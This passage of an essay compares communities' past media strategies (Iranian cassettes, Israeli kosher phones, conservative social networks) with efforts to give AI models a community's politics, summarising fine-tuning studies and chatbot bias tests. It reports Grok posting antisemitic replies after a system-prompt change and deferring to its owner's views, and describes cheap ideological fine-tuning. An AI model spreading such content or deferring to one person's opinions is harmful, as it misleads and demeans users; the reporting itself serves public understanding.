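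It also gave power to Salem's executives, who did not necessarily represent the community. Craig Silverman, a Salem host, lost his job mid-broadcast after criticising Donald Trump. Listeners who had welcomed a station free of secular control had no more say in that decision than Herman Hahn's congregation had in Buffalo.

### Cassettes in Iran

The movement that brought Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini to power spread his message on audio cassettes, without needing a broadcasting station or network. Khomeini was in exile, first in Iraq and then in Paris, while the Shah's government controlled Iranian broadcasting. His supporters, many of them students, recorded his sermons and circulated the tapes. PBS's *Politics and the Press in Iran* (2004) describes the tapes as the main link between the religious leaders abroad and the opposition at home from late 1977 until the monarchy fell on 11 February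 1979. The movement also used leaflets, improvised newspapers and graffiti. In *Small media, big revolution* (1994), Sreberny and Mohammadi, who both took part in the revolution, trace how these media spread it.

The movement owned the content, which ordinary Iranians could play on their own tape players. Copying a tape was cheap, and there was no transmitter for the government to switch off. The hardest part to build was a network of people who trusted one another, and that already existed in thousands of mosques.

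The effect of the tapes themselves is hard to judge. The Shah had begun to relax censorship in 1977, under pressure from human rights groups and the new American administration, and secular critics were publishing open letters against him. Khomeini also had the support of the mosques, and might have succeeded with leaflets instead. A movement that used tapes and failed would be much less famous, so this example may overstate how much tapes help.

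Once in power, the religious leaders who had got around the old regime's censorship wanted media infrastructure of their own. They took over or sold off major newspapers, turned radio and television into outlets for the revolution's ideology, and renamed the old Ministry of Information while leaving its censorship role much the same.

### When groups build their own infrastructure

None of these groups gave up a useful medium completely. How much of it they tried to own depended largely on who else owned it. Luther could use commercial presses because there were many printers and none could stop the others. Evangelicals faced two networks with nearly the same policy, so they had to find other stations and form an association. A group usually distributes its content through somebody else's equipment if it can. It pays for infrastructure itself when the owners shut it out, or when it has enough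 money or power to take over.

By that reasoning, most communities will use a model someone else built for as long as they can get the answers they want from it. Communities that use open-weight models are closer to Luther's position than to that of the evangelicals in 1931, because no company can recall a copy. Those that rely on a company's service are closer to Coughlin's position on CBS. They can move to a competitor, but this won't help if the large companies all adopt the same rule.

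A printing press reproduced Luther's words as he wrote them, and a radio transmitter broadcast Coughlin's without adding opinions. A language model composes its answers, so a church that uses another organization's model also adopts some of that model's content. Owning the infrastructure therefore matters more for AI than it did for radio. But full ownership would require a church to train its own base model, which is much harder than buying a radio station.

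These communities also relied heavily on institutions they already had. Most of the preachers who spread the Reformation already had a pulpit, Khomeini had the mosques, and the Amish church could enforce a rule about telephones because members feared expulsion. CIP's community models lacked such support. A loose political movement would lack it too, and would have to win users one at a time, as Coughlin did.

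These cases exaggerate both the power of new media and the strength of the reaction, because people remember the ones in which a medium helped to change a country or split a church. Rubin's data on printing and the Reformation show how misleading famous examples can be. In a simple comparison across Europe, printing cities were slightly less likely than others to turn Protestant. But of the leading German-speaking printing cities of the 1480s and 1490s, 60% had turned Protestant by 1530, compared with about a third of all German-speaking cities.

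The cases chosen also leave out groups that adopted a medium with little dispute. In 1902, eight years before the Old Order Amish ban, most of the organisers of the Conestoga Telephone and Telegraph Company belonged to an Amish Mennonite congregation in the same county.

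## How communities handled the internet and social media

Father Coughlin's listeners could enjoy his broadcasts without knowing anyone else who owned a radio. A telephone or a social network is useless to its only user and becomes more useful as other people join, which economists call a network effect. Ten people can form 45 different pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, although the advantage of a larger network grows more slowly than the number of pairs because most people want to reach only a few dozen others. Even so, a community that leaves a shared network to build its own loses touch with everyone who stays behind.

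Haredi Jews in Israel mostly filtered the internet and social media, and they got much more of what they wanted than the many American conservatives who tried to build their own versions.

### The kosher phone

By 2004, Israeli mobile phones offered "content services", which according to Al-Monitor (2016) included chat rooms and call centres for sports news and gossip. Leading rabbis set up the Rabbinical Committee for Communications to deal with these services. Globes' *Cellcom, Pele-Phone to market “kosher” cellphones* reports that the rabbis asked Jacob Weinroth, a lawyer who had studied at the Ponevezh Yeshiva, to negotiate with the phone companies. Haredi newspapers also stopped carrying mobile-phone advertisements, which gave the rabbis some commercial leverage.

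At first only one operator, Mirs, agreed to the committee's terms. *Kosher phone*, by Levinson and Klian, reports that Mirs launched three handsets, which displayed a special image when switched on to prevent imitations. The committee later complained that users could get round Mirs's blocks, and two larger operators, Cellcom and Pele-Phone, brought out kosher phones. Partner, which had refused the committee's terms, eventually accepted them, as Kalian reported in *Partner to provide kosher cell phones*. The companies had little to invent, since a kosher phone was a simple phone with most of its functions disabled.

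*Haredi Society and the Internet*, published in 2022 by the Israeli security think tank INSS, explains how the kosher phone system works. The basic phone makes calls but has no text messages, camera, video, radio or internet. Its number starts with digits reserved for kosher lines, so people can tell whether a caller has an approved phone. The committee that approves the phones also decides which numbers they can't reach. People who need the internet for work can get a different device with email, WhatsApp and websites that rabbis have approved.

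The special number probably did more than the missing camera to make people comply. Firstpost's *Explained* (2022) reports that parents without an approved number can't enrol their children in school, and that a man with an outside phone doesn't count towards the ten needed for public prayer. Children in families with smartphones have trouble finding a marriage partner. Mirs also promised cheaper calls between subscribers as more people joined. Each family that took a kosher number therefore made it more awkward for the next family not to have one, a network effect that helped the rabbis. Subscribers stayed on the national telephone network, so they could still ring a plumber or a bank.

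Firstpost reported about 500,000 kosher phones in 2022, and The Jerusalem Post reported about 600,000 users in 2024. Some users also carry an ordinary smartphone. One estate agent told reporters that he revered his rabbis but couldn't do his job without a smartphone. A mother of eight said that many women kept two phones because the committee had blocked support lines for domestic and sexual abuse. The committee had also blocked government welfare agencies and groups that help people leave the community.

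In early 2026, Army Radio found tens of thousands of phone numbers blocked, including a psychiatric hotline for preventing suicide. One operator, Rami Levy Communications, told the station that the committee chooses the numbers at its discretion, under agreements that subscribers sign, according to The Jerusalem Post. Rabbis had created the committee to deal with gossip and pornography, but it also came to decide whether a woman could call for help about a violent husband.

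The committee needed the state's help to keep this power. In 2022 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, ordered operators to let people keep their kosher numbers when they switched to smartphones, so the special digits would no longer have identified a kosher phone. The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines* quotes a Haredi party leader calling Hendel a "rude dictator". In July 2024, parliament passed a law that makes people give up their kosher number if they switch to a smartphone. Haredi politicians won votes for it by agreeing to give another minister control of a unit that polices illegal building.

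The committee also depends on equipment it doesn't own. When Israel planned to close its older mobile networks, about 150,000 Haredi devices were at risk of losing service, according to The Yeshiva World's *WILL KOSHER PHONES GO DARK?* Lobbying delayed part of the closure in 2023, and the committee then helped bring dozens of newer models to market, many from India and China.

### Filters and a rally at a baseball stadium

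The rabbis were slower to approve a smartphone, so ordinary ones spread through the community largely in secret. Bans on the internet were failing in America as well. On 20 May 2012, some 40,000 Haredi men filled Citi Field, a baseball stadium in New York, to hear rabbis speak about the internet's dangers. The Forward's *Orthodox Rally for a More Kosher Internet*, written beforehand, noted that the event had its own Twitter account. One of the rabbis leading the rally called unfiltered internet completely unkosher, but the organisers accepted that people would go online and told them to use filters. The programme opened with a Kosher Tech Expo. One faction of the Satmar Hasidim was expected to stay away because it opposed even filtered internet at home.

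Keene's *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?* describes how the concerns aired at the stadium fed a "cottage industry" of kosher technology. But the industry had already begun by then. The Technology Awareness Group (TAG), which sponsored the rally, dates its founding to 2009. It now has more than 50 centres and hundreds of volunteers, who install filters mostly for free and will also remove the FM radio from an MP3 player. The year after the rally, another organisation held a "Filterthon" in Brooklyn, offering a filter and a call centre for a small monthly fee, according to Venishmartem's *‘Filterthon’ Takes Flatbush By Storm* (2013). *How Crown Heights Came to Have Its Own Safety Office* describes a truck that parked in another Brooklyn neighbourhood every Wednesday for years, where residents could get filters put on their phones.

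Some of the enthusiasm may have been commercial. *Ultra-Orthodox Jews Rally to Discuss Risks of Internet*, a news report reposted by the Cult Education Institute, linked the rabbinical group behind the rally to a company that sold filtering software. But much of the work was unpaid. TAG runs a helpline 20 hours a day, and a loose political movement might struggle to find volunteers for a similar one.

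Filtering didn't keep Haredim offline. The *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* (Cahaner and Malach, 2025) reports that 28% of Israeli Haredim used the internet in 2008, 42% in 2015 and 69% in the latest figures, compared with 94% of other Jews. A telephone survey of 795 people put the figure higher, at about 80%, according to the Internet Society's *Internet and The Ultra-Orthodox Community In Israel* (2022). Even that may be too low, because respondents had reason to hide their internet use. Some leaders, particularly in the Gur Hasidic movement, had ruled that internet users couldn't lead prayers or even raise their own children (Israel National News).

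Haredim also use the internet differently from other Jews. Regev and Miletzky (2026) found in *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025* that 53% of Haredi families had a connection at home, compared with 94% of other Jewish families. Many Haredim go online at work or in paid internet rooms instead. Email and government services were among the most common uses, while only 14% used social networks or discussion groups. About 39% used WhatsApp, compared with roughly nine in ten other Jews.

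The INSS article concludes that the rabbis' strategy worked. It cites as evidence that 85% of Haredim avoided social networks in 2020 and that about 78% of their home connections had filters. It also notes that mobile internet use doubled from 15% to 30% after two leading rabbis permitted a filtered version for work in 2014. The increase could mean people waited for permission, or that the rabbis permitted what many were about to do anyway. The low use of social networks is better evidence of success, though network effects may partly explain it, since someone whose relatives and friends aren't on Facebook has little reason to join.

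### Conservatives build their own networks

Gab opened in 2016 as a social network for people who thought Twitter and Facebook removed too many posts. Apple wouldn't carry its app, and Google dropped it in 2017. In October 2018, after a man who had posted on Gab murdered eleven people at a synagogue in Pittsburgh, the companies that hosted the site and handled its payments cut it off. Gab survived by running its own servers, but it remained small.

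Parler, a similar network, lost its suppliers at the height of its popularity. On 6 January 2021 a crowd of Donald Trump's supporters attacked the Capitol, and some of them had used Parler to organise. Its app topped the download charts that week, according to Computer Weekly. *Apple, Amazon remove Parler over accusations the platform helped incite Capitol attacks* (Gurman and Day, 2021) reports that Google removed the app that Friday, Apple followed, and Amazon decided to stop hosting the site from Sunday night. As with Coughlin, having several separate suppliers did not protect Parler.

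Parler's chief executive, John Matze, expected the site to be offline for a week and said that several hosts were competing for its business, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Eleven days after the shutdown, Parler still had only a bare-bones web page, which relied on a Russian-owned service, and a judge had refused to order Amazon to resume hosting it (Rosenblatt, 2021, *Parler loses early legal battle*). The site returned in February but never regained its momentum. A company bought it in 2023 and promptly closed it, saying that no reasonable person still thought a Twitter clone for conservatives was a viable business. Later owners revived it.

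When Trump's company launched Truth Social in 2022, it tried to avoid Parler's fate by hiring smaller, politically sympathetic hosting companies, including the video site Rumble. Reuters reported that server problems then left hundreds of thousands of people on a waiting list until April. The company still couldn't avoid the big technology firms entirely. In a filing quoted by PolicyRisk, it said it may rely on Apple's and Google's app stores for downloads.

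In April 2024, Truth Social had about 113,000 daily app users in the United States, according to CNN's *Truth Social keeps shrinking despite the Trump trial and looming election*. X, formerly Twitter, had 34.2 million, according to KRDO, a Colorado television station. X therefore had about 300 times as many users and 90,000 times as many possible pairs of users. A year later, Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* found that 3% of American adults ever used Truth Social, while 21% used X, 71% used Facebook, and 4% used Bluesky, which many people on the left prefer.

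Trump's return to the presidency helped Truth Social only briefly. Political Wire's *Trump’s Truth Social Faces a Sharp Decline in Traffic* (2026) reports that the network peaked at 420,000 daily users in June 2025 but averaged about 260,000 in September 2026, on a different measure from CNN's. theRighting's *Truth Social Suffers Fewest Number of Visits in More Than a Year* (2026) reports 11.8 million visits in October, down from 19.5 million a year earlier, and attributes the decline to the unpopular war with Iran. If that is right, the network's size depends heavily on interest in one member, Trump.

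Truth Social's revenue makes it look more like a presidential news wire than a community. *The Only Thing Driving Truth Social's Revenue* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company took in about $3 million in the third quarter of 2026. About $1.3 million of that came from selling trading firms and other customers slightly faster access to posts, chiefly Trump's.

Many Truth Social users never left the shared networks. CNBC's *Trump's Truth Social struggles to grow its user base* reported that about half were also on X and that Truth Social offered little that X didn't. Activists who want to persuade or annoy their opponents have to use the same networks as them. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 also resolved much of the original complaint.

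However, network effects are only part of the explanation. Axios' *MAGA media sites fizzle as infighting splinters messaging* (2026) found that most major conservative news apps had grown little or not at all over the previous one to two years. The Daily Wire and The Blaze were losing downloads and traffic, even though people can read either without their friends joining.

### Rebuilt search engines and encyclopedias

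Two religious search engines, I'mHalal and SeekFind, never became serious rivals to Google, even though people can also use a search engine without their friends joining. I'mHalal, which opened in the Netherlands in 2009, took results from other search engines and warned Muslim users when a search was likely to produce forbidden material. SeekFind, a Christian engine, searched only websites that fitted its statement of faith. I'mHalal closed within a few years, as did Muxlim, a Finnish social network for Muslims. Search does have a network effect, though a weaker one than social networks have. An engine with more users gets more clicks, which can be used to improve its results by showing which ones people find useful.

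Andrew Schlafly, a lawyer who taught homeschooled teenagers, founded Conservapedia in 2006 because he thought Wikipedia was biased against Christians and conservatives. It runs on the same free software as Wikipedia, but Schlafly couldn't copy Wikipedia's crowd of volunteers. An encyclopedia with more readers attracts more editors, whose articles bring in more readers. After almost twenty years, Conservapedia had tens of thousands of articles, while the English Wikipedia had about seven million.

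Musk's company xAI used its AI model, Grok, to write encyclopedia articles without needing many volunteers. Its encyclopedia, Grokipedia, opened in October 2025 with about 885,000 articles, many times more than Conservapedia had. This is good evidence that AI can do work that a small group's members can't, but weaker evidence that a small group could build something similar, because xAI is one of the largest AI companies. Grokipedia also drew on Wikipedia, since some of its articles were close copies of Wikipedia's.

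### When a government can block the rivals

A government can stop network effects from favouring foreign platforms by keeping its citizens off them. China blocked Facebook and Twitter in 2009 and later most of Google's services, so people who joined WeChat, the main Chinese messaging app, didn't have to leave friends behind on Facebook. WeChat now has more than a billion users. The blocks were one reason for its success, but Chinese companies also had a huge home market that could pay for good products, and some were already strong before China blocked their foreign competitors.

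Iran has had more trouble moving people off foreign networks. Its National Information Network keeps domestic services running when the authorities cut the connection to the rest of the world, as they did for about a week in November 2019. But tens of millions of Iranians were already using the messaging app Telegram when the government blocked it in 2018. Many kept using it through software that disguised their traffic, partly because their friends were on it and partly because they didn't trust the domestic apps the government was promoting.

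Churches and political movements normally can't block anything for people outside their own institutions. The rabbinical committee is unusual because it can block phone numbers for half a million people, and a law protects the special digits used in kosher phone numbers. In its power to block, the kosher phone system is more like Iran's network than like Truth Social.

### How far the lesson carries to AI

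A chatbot is useful even if only one person uses it. A Baptist church's chatbot can answer questions about baptism just as well with 200 users as with millions. The main disadvantage of a small social network is that it has few people to connect with. That doesn't apply to a chatbot, so Truth Social's failure to grow is a poor reason to predict that community AIs will fail.

Two rebuilt platforms, Truth Social and Conservapedia, started from free software but were short of people. An open-weight model can already write, translate and explain, so a community that downloads one starts with most of what its members want from a chatbot.

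On the other hand, training the best model has a very high fixed cost, however few customers there are to share it. If a model cost $1 billion to train, that would come to $1 each for a billion users and $1,000 each for a million. A community can avoid the expense by adapting someone else's model, but then it relies on other organisations to keep releasing good ones. Larger developers also learn from more conversations, and businesses have more reason to connect their services to a popular assistant. These indirect network effects don't seem overwhelming so far, since open-weight models have stayed within months of the leaders.

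Network effects could become stronger again if people's AI agents start dealing with one another on their behalf. A community's agent that couldn't make an appointment with a hospital's agent would be like a telephone that could only call other members. Shared technical standards would prevent this, just as a kosher phone works because it uses the same network as other phones.

Communities that build their own AI systems would share only part of Parler's dependence on suppliers. Amazon can't switch off a model that runs on a church's own computer. But most people would rather use a phone app, and Apple and Google could remove a community's chatbot from their stores as easily as they removed Parler.

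Members can also use more than one chatbot, just as half of Truth Social's users kept using X. Someone might ask a church's AI about divorce and ChatGPT about a spreadsheet. This makes a community AI easier to launch, because members can try it without giving up other chatbots, but they may ask it very few questions.

A kosher phone number showed neighbours and schools who had complied, and it became more valuable as others adopted it. A community's own chatbot lacks this network effect, which is a drawback if the community wants its members to use nothing else, because people cannot tell from talking to a neighbour which chatbot that neighbour uses. Services that let people text an AI already reach some kosher phones, Keene reports, which is partly why Haredi rabbis in America began a campaign against AI in January 2026.

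## Can a group give a model its own politics?

A community that downloads an open-weight model gets somebody else's opinions along with its abilities. Replacing those opinions was already cheap in early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. The researcher David Rozado gave ChatGPT 15 political quizzes, and its answers scored as left-leaning on 14 of them. He then made a right-leaning model, which he called RightWingGPT.

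In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado (2023) describes how he gave a model right-leaning politics. He first chose the views it should express: Christian and family values, low taxes, free markets, a strong military, patriotism, and some willingness to give up civil liberties for security. He then compiled 354 right-leaning answers to quiz questions and 224 longer answers on political subjects, checking them by hand and borrowing from conservative writers such as Thomas Sowell and Roger Scruton. He enlarged the collection by using one OpenAI model to reword the questions, then fine-tuned another, from the GPT-3.5 family, through OpenAI's own service. The computing cost less than $300, including trial runs and testing.

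RightWingGPT consistently gave right-of-centre answers, even on quizzes that Rozado hadn't used in training. That is a fairly easy test, because political quizzes resemble one another. Everyone who talked to it in a private demonstration also agreed that it leaned right. Rozado meant the model as a warning. He thinks AI should stay neutral on questions that evidence can't settle, and he expected slanted chatbots to attract people who want their existing beliefs confirmed.

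RightWingGPT depended on OpenAI's service, but other researchers soon did similar work on open-weight models. Brown University's *Researchers show how AI tools can be tuned* (2024) describes a method that makes small adjustments to Llama and Mistral models. The researchers showed a model each question with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, and trained it to prefer one side. A team at the University of Southern California, which worked on ChatGPT 3.5 and a small Llama model, concluded that all such models are "vulnerable to ideological manipulation", according to USC Viterbi's *How easy is it to get AIs to talk like a partisan?*

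### Two tests of Arya

These were all demonstrations by researchers. By contrast, Gab, a political community's own company, sells its chatbot, Arya, to the public. Two tests of Arya led to very different conclusions.

Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* compared Arya with six other chatbots in about September 2025. The researchers used the Political Compass Test, which has 62 statements to agree or disagree with, and a shorter Pew quiz that sorts Americans into groups ranging from "progressive left" to "faith and flag conservative". They asked each question three times, in a fresh conversation with neutral wording, and entered the most frequent answer. If a chatbot refused, they told it up to five times to choose an option.

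The Pew quiz placed Arya in its most right-wing category, "faith and flag conservative", and the Political Compass placed it as the most conservative of the seven chatbots. Arya rated Republicans at 70 out of 100 and Democrats at 20, while nearly every other chatbot either gave both parties 50 or declined to answer. But on 34 of 80 questions (42.5%), it didn't give the same answer all three times. It also garbled the options, turning "Strongly agree" into "agreeStrongly". The researchers acknowledge that using the most frequent answer made Arya look more consistent than it was.

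Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, failed in a different way. It runs on Perplexity, a commercial AI search service, and Brookings found little sign that anyone had fine-tuned it. Truth Social seems to have changed mainly which sources the chatbot cites, and it cited the same handful of conservative outlets for every question. Its answers still placed it left of centre on the Political Compass and in the "outsider left" on the Pew quiz. This is a warning for any community that plans to rely on retrieval, but it was not a very fair test of the method, because many of the articles were irrelevant. When asked about public broadcasting, for example, Truth Search cited one article on the subject and others on education, the Chinese Communist Party and the January 6th Committee.

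In June 2026 the Washington Post got nearly the opposite result for Arya. It put political questions designed by researchers to six models and asked for answers of 30 words. A reporter then judged whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* gives these shares:

| Model | Left-leaning only | Right-leaning only | Both |
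|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | 80% | 3% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% | 7% | 23% |
| Gab's Arya | 50% | 3% | 47% |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% | 0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.3 | 40% | 33% | 27% |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% | 0% | 93% |

Accounts of Arya's result differ slightly. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that Arya made a left-leaning argument twelve times more often than a right-leaning one, but 50% left-only answers and 3% right-only answers give a ratio of more than sixteen to one. GPT-5.5's single right-only answer counted as 3%, so the Post probably asked about 30 questions. In that case Arya gave about 15 left-only answers and one right-only answer. Under either ratio Arya leaned left, which would surprise a customer who bought it for its conservative principles.

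Several differences between the tests could explain the conflict:

- *The format of the questions.* Brookings made the chatbots choose from a list, while the Post had them write and then looked at which arguments they used. A model can learn to pick the conservative option without learning to argue for it.
- *The length of the answers.* In 30 words a model may have room for only the first argument that comes up, and that may be the one most common in its original training text.
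- *The way in.* Brookings used the paid version of Arya. The Post tested "the AI models behind" the chatbots, which could mean that it reached them through an API, the connection that programmers use. If so, Arya may have answered without the system prompt that Gab's own site supplies.
- *The date.* About nine months passed between the tests. A small company that adapts other people's models may switch to a new one in that time and fail to carry all of its changes over.

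Arya's inconsistency makes each of these explanations more plausible. A model that changes its answer to the same question in the same format could easily change it when a tester asks in a new way. Gab didn't respond to the Post's request for comment, and neither test shows which explanation is right. Together, the tests suggest that Gab gave Arya conservative positions that appear in some settings but not in others.

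### What the tests miss

Grok's results depended heavily on the quiz. In the Brookings test, it had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier study, but the Pew quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Quizzes reveal little about Gemini, which refused to answer at all, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often refused. Scores for written answers can also mislead. The Decoder points out that some right-leaning positions in the Post's test conflict with the scientific consensus, so an accurate answer can be scored as left-leaning.

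A model's average political score can also hide strong views. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 43 models on 1,221 votes in Congress, along with Supreme Court cases and survey questions, and placed them on the same scale as politicians, judges and voters. Many models looked moderate overall only because their extreme positions cancelled out. The same model could be to the left of strong Democrats on one subject and to the right of strong Republicans on another. A church that cares about abortion and little else should therefore judge a model by its answers on abortion rather than by its overall score.

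The same researchers tested whether a model's politics affect the people who talk to it. Voters who discussed an issue with a model moved towards its position by 3.5 percentage points on average. That shift came entirely from conversations in which the researchers had told the model to argue for one side. Those conversations moved people by over 10 points more than ordinary ones, which had no detectable effect. So the background slant that quizzes measure may matter less than people fear, though a chatbot told to campaign could matter a good deal.

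Still, mainstream models lean left in too many kinds of test for the result to be an accident of one method. The lean also appears on questions about politics outside the United States. University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that when a team gave several chatbots a Danish newspaper's election quiz, all of them scored at the centre or to the left of it.

### Grok and its owner

Elon Musk has far more control over Grok than any church or activist group is likely to have over a model. His company, xAI, trains it from scratch and can change it at any stage. He has often complained that it is too "woke", and xAI has revised it repeatedly, sometimes within hours of a complaint.

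In July 2025 a user asked Grok to name the biggest threat to Western civilisation, and the reply was "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologised for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. According to Brookings, the reply from the version released the next day was "sub-replacement fertility rates".

The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by putting 41 political questions from a survey organisation to Grok. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* explains that the reporters recreated earlier versions of Grok by using the system prompts xAI had given it at different times. By 11 July the updates had moved more than half of the answers to the right, especially on government and the economy. But about a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's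 *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). Brookings attributes Grok's shift mainly to fine-tuning, but the answers changed when the Times reporters changed the system prompt, which suggests that the prompt caused much of the shift.

The prompt also contributed to Grok's worst failure. Over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok to assume that the media were biased and not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". At first the results were merely partisan. Fortune (2025) reported that Grok told one user that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental", and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation. Within days it was posting antisemitic comments and invoking Hitler, as Czopek (2025) recounts in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*

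xAI blamed a mistake in its software. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes its explanation that a change made late on 7 July had accidentally brought back a set of old instructions, which affected how Grok interpreted users' posts. They stayed in force for 16 hours. The company removed the code and began publishing the new system prompt. It had made similar promises before. After Grok engaged in Holocaust denial in May, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and said it would stop anyone from changing the prompts without review, according to the U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

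Grok 4, which came out the same week, often looked up Musk's opinion before answering questions on sensitive subjects, which xAI said it hadn't intended. AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed this with the question "Should we colonize Mars?" According to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), xAI said this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and changed the system prompt while it worked on a fix to the model itself. A religious community might want a model that consults a bishop or a council in this way, but it would want to choose the authority and the subjects itself, in advance.

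Digital Watch's *Musk's influence puts Grok at the centre of AI bias debate* reports that later changes brought Grok back towards neutrality. In the Post's June 2026 test, Grok gave more right-only answers than any other model (33%), but slightly more of its answers were left-only (40%). Its answer on trans rights matched Musk's public position exactly. Whether xAI has failed depends on what it wanted. Its stated aim is neutrality, and Grok's answers were closer to balanced overall than GPT-5.5's, but Grok took different sides on different questions and seldom presented both.

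A community that writes a system prompt will have the same difficulty and fewer engineers to fix it. An instruction such as "be politically incorrect" doesn't list the opinions it is meant to change. The model has to infer what sort of speaker would follow it, and some people who describe themselves that way online are antisemites. An instruction to follow a named catechism is safer because it refers to a specific text.

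### Models and their makers

Musk's interventions are unusually public. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) looked for signs of less public ones in 19 models from the United States, China, Russia, Europe and the Middle East. Because models' answers to direct political questions vary with the wording, they instead asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in up to six languages. A typical request was "Tell me about Edward Snowden." In a new conversation, they showed the same model its description and asked how the writer probably felt about the person, from "very negative" to "very positive". They then compared the ratings of people associated with particular causes, such as equality or nationalisation.

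The differences were regional. Western models rated people associated with human rights, equality and minority groups relatively favourably. The two models from Arab countries, Jais and Silma, rated them less favourably and were at the conservative and nationalist end of the range. American models answering in English gave much better ratings to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models answering in Chinese. The Chinese models gave better ratings to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

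The same model could also take a different view when asked in Chinese than when asked in English, presumably because it had learned from different writers in each language. But language doesn't explain all the differences, since Chinese companies' models also differed from one another in Chinese. Baidu's model, made for the Chinese market, was closer to official Chinese positions than Alibaba's, which competes abroad.

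The phrase "creators' ideology" slightly oversimplifies these results. Buyl and colleagues didn't try to identify causes, because companies reveal so little about how they make their models. Among the American models, Google's Gemini was the most progressive and Grok was at the other end. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic resembled Grok more than Gemini, which few people would guess from the companies' reputations. The Post found that DeepSeek, a Chinese model, was nearly as left-leaning as OpenAI's on American political questions. A government or company may closely control a model's answers on the subjects it cares about, such as Hong Kong, and leave its other answers as the training text shaped them.

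In *AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators* (Dolan, 2026), Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, says the effects may be small in isolation but could add up when so many people use the models. He and his colleagues don't want regulators to demand neutrality, which they think nobody can define. They would rather regulators prevent monopolies, and they suggest that governments might encourage home-grown models that reflect local views.

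### Training on a different encyclopedia

A model can also show its politics in how it responds to people who argue with it. If a conservative and a progressive make equally good arguments for the same policy, an even-handed model should accept both arguments about equally often. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues tested this on four open-weight models and later retrained two of them.

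The researchers had AI models play users who argued for five turns about statements from the Political Compass. To separate the user's politics from the position, they made users of every persuasion argue both sides. A left-wing user might oppose a tax increase because it burdens workers, and a right-wing user because the state is overreaching. A panel of other models judged whether the tested model had accepted the user's argument. After statistical adjustment, the tested models accepted left-wing users' arguments 13.6 percentage points more often than right-wing users', even when both defended the same position. When users defended a conservative position, the tested models accepted it from 37% of left-wing users but 11% of those on the radical right.

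The researchers then tested whether fine-tuning on different text could change this. They took 52,304 political articles that exist on both Wikipedia and Grokipedia, the encyclopedia that Grok wrote. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the Wikipedia versions and another on the Grokipedia versions, with identical settings, and repeated the debates.

In the smaller model, with eight billion parameters, the gap in favour of left-wing users was 16.2 points before extra training, 13.1 after training on Wikipedia and −1.2 after training on Grokipedia. The corresponding figures for a model four times as large were 14.3, 8.6 and 0.1. After the Grokipedia training, the smaller model's raw acceptance rates favoured right-wing users, especially the radical right. But the adjusted gap of −1.2 is too small to distinguish from zero, so it is safer to conclude that the training erased the gap than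 that it reversed it.

This is better evidence of a deep change than RightWingGPT's quiz scores. Rozado trained his model on the kind of answers he wanted. The encyclopedia articles contained no examples of how to respond to a left-wing or right-wing user, yet training on them changed how the models responded to such users. However, the users were simulated, and the researchers warn that the retrained models don't reproduce Grok. The larger model also changed less, with a difference of 8.5 points between the two encyclopedias, compared with 14.4 for the smaller model. With only two models, that may mean nothing, but if larger models generally change less, a community that wants the best available model will find it harder to change that model's politics.

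Few communities have 52,000 articles on politics written from their own point of view. A community could have an AI write them, as xAI did, but it would then have to check the articles for the AI's own political leanings.

### Why the old answers come back

Arya's changing answers, Truth Search's left-leaning scores and the one-third of Grok's answers that moved the wrong way all suggest that customised models tend to revert towards their original politics. The usual explanation is base training, in which a model learns from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) which arguments usually go with which subjects. Fine-tuning on a few hundred examples adjusts those associations without replacing them. The model gives the new answer when a question resembles the examples, but the older associations have more influence when it doesn't. Even the encyclopedia experiment used only about 165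 million tokens for the smaller model, less than 0.02% of one trillion.

That would explain a pull to the left if the original text leans left. Musk thinks it does, and complained that "The right doesn't write very much!" in a post quoted by Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler*. Brookings points to Wikipedia and to the large share of training text that comes from Reddit, whose users lean left. Rozado suspected that the lean came from news organisations, universities and social media, but also from the people companies pay to rate answers.

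However, The Decoder's *Elon Musk's chatbot Grok leans much further to the left* reports that base models looked close to neutral when Rozado later tested them directly. That might mean the slant comes from the companies' fine-tuning. But the base models' answers were often incoherent, so Rozado didn't put much weight on them, and a slant from base training might become visible only once fine-tuning has taught a model to answer properly. Bhatia and colleagues found that two ordinary fine-tuning datasets pushed the same model to different stances on immigration, which also points to fine-tuning. Developers may also train on the outputs of other companies' chatbots and so inherit those chatbots' opinions, a possibility The Decoder raises about Grok.

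The answer affects which version of a model a community should start with. Most people who adapt an open-weight model start with a version that a company has already fine-tuned for conversation. If the unwanted opinions come mainly from that fine-tuning, a community could avoid many of them by starting with the base model and doing all the fine-tuning itself, though this is more work. If they come from base training, the community will inherit them either way and can only outweigh them by training the model on enough text of its own.

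### What it costs

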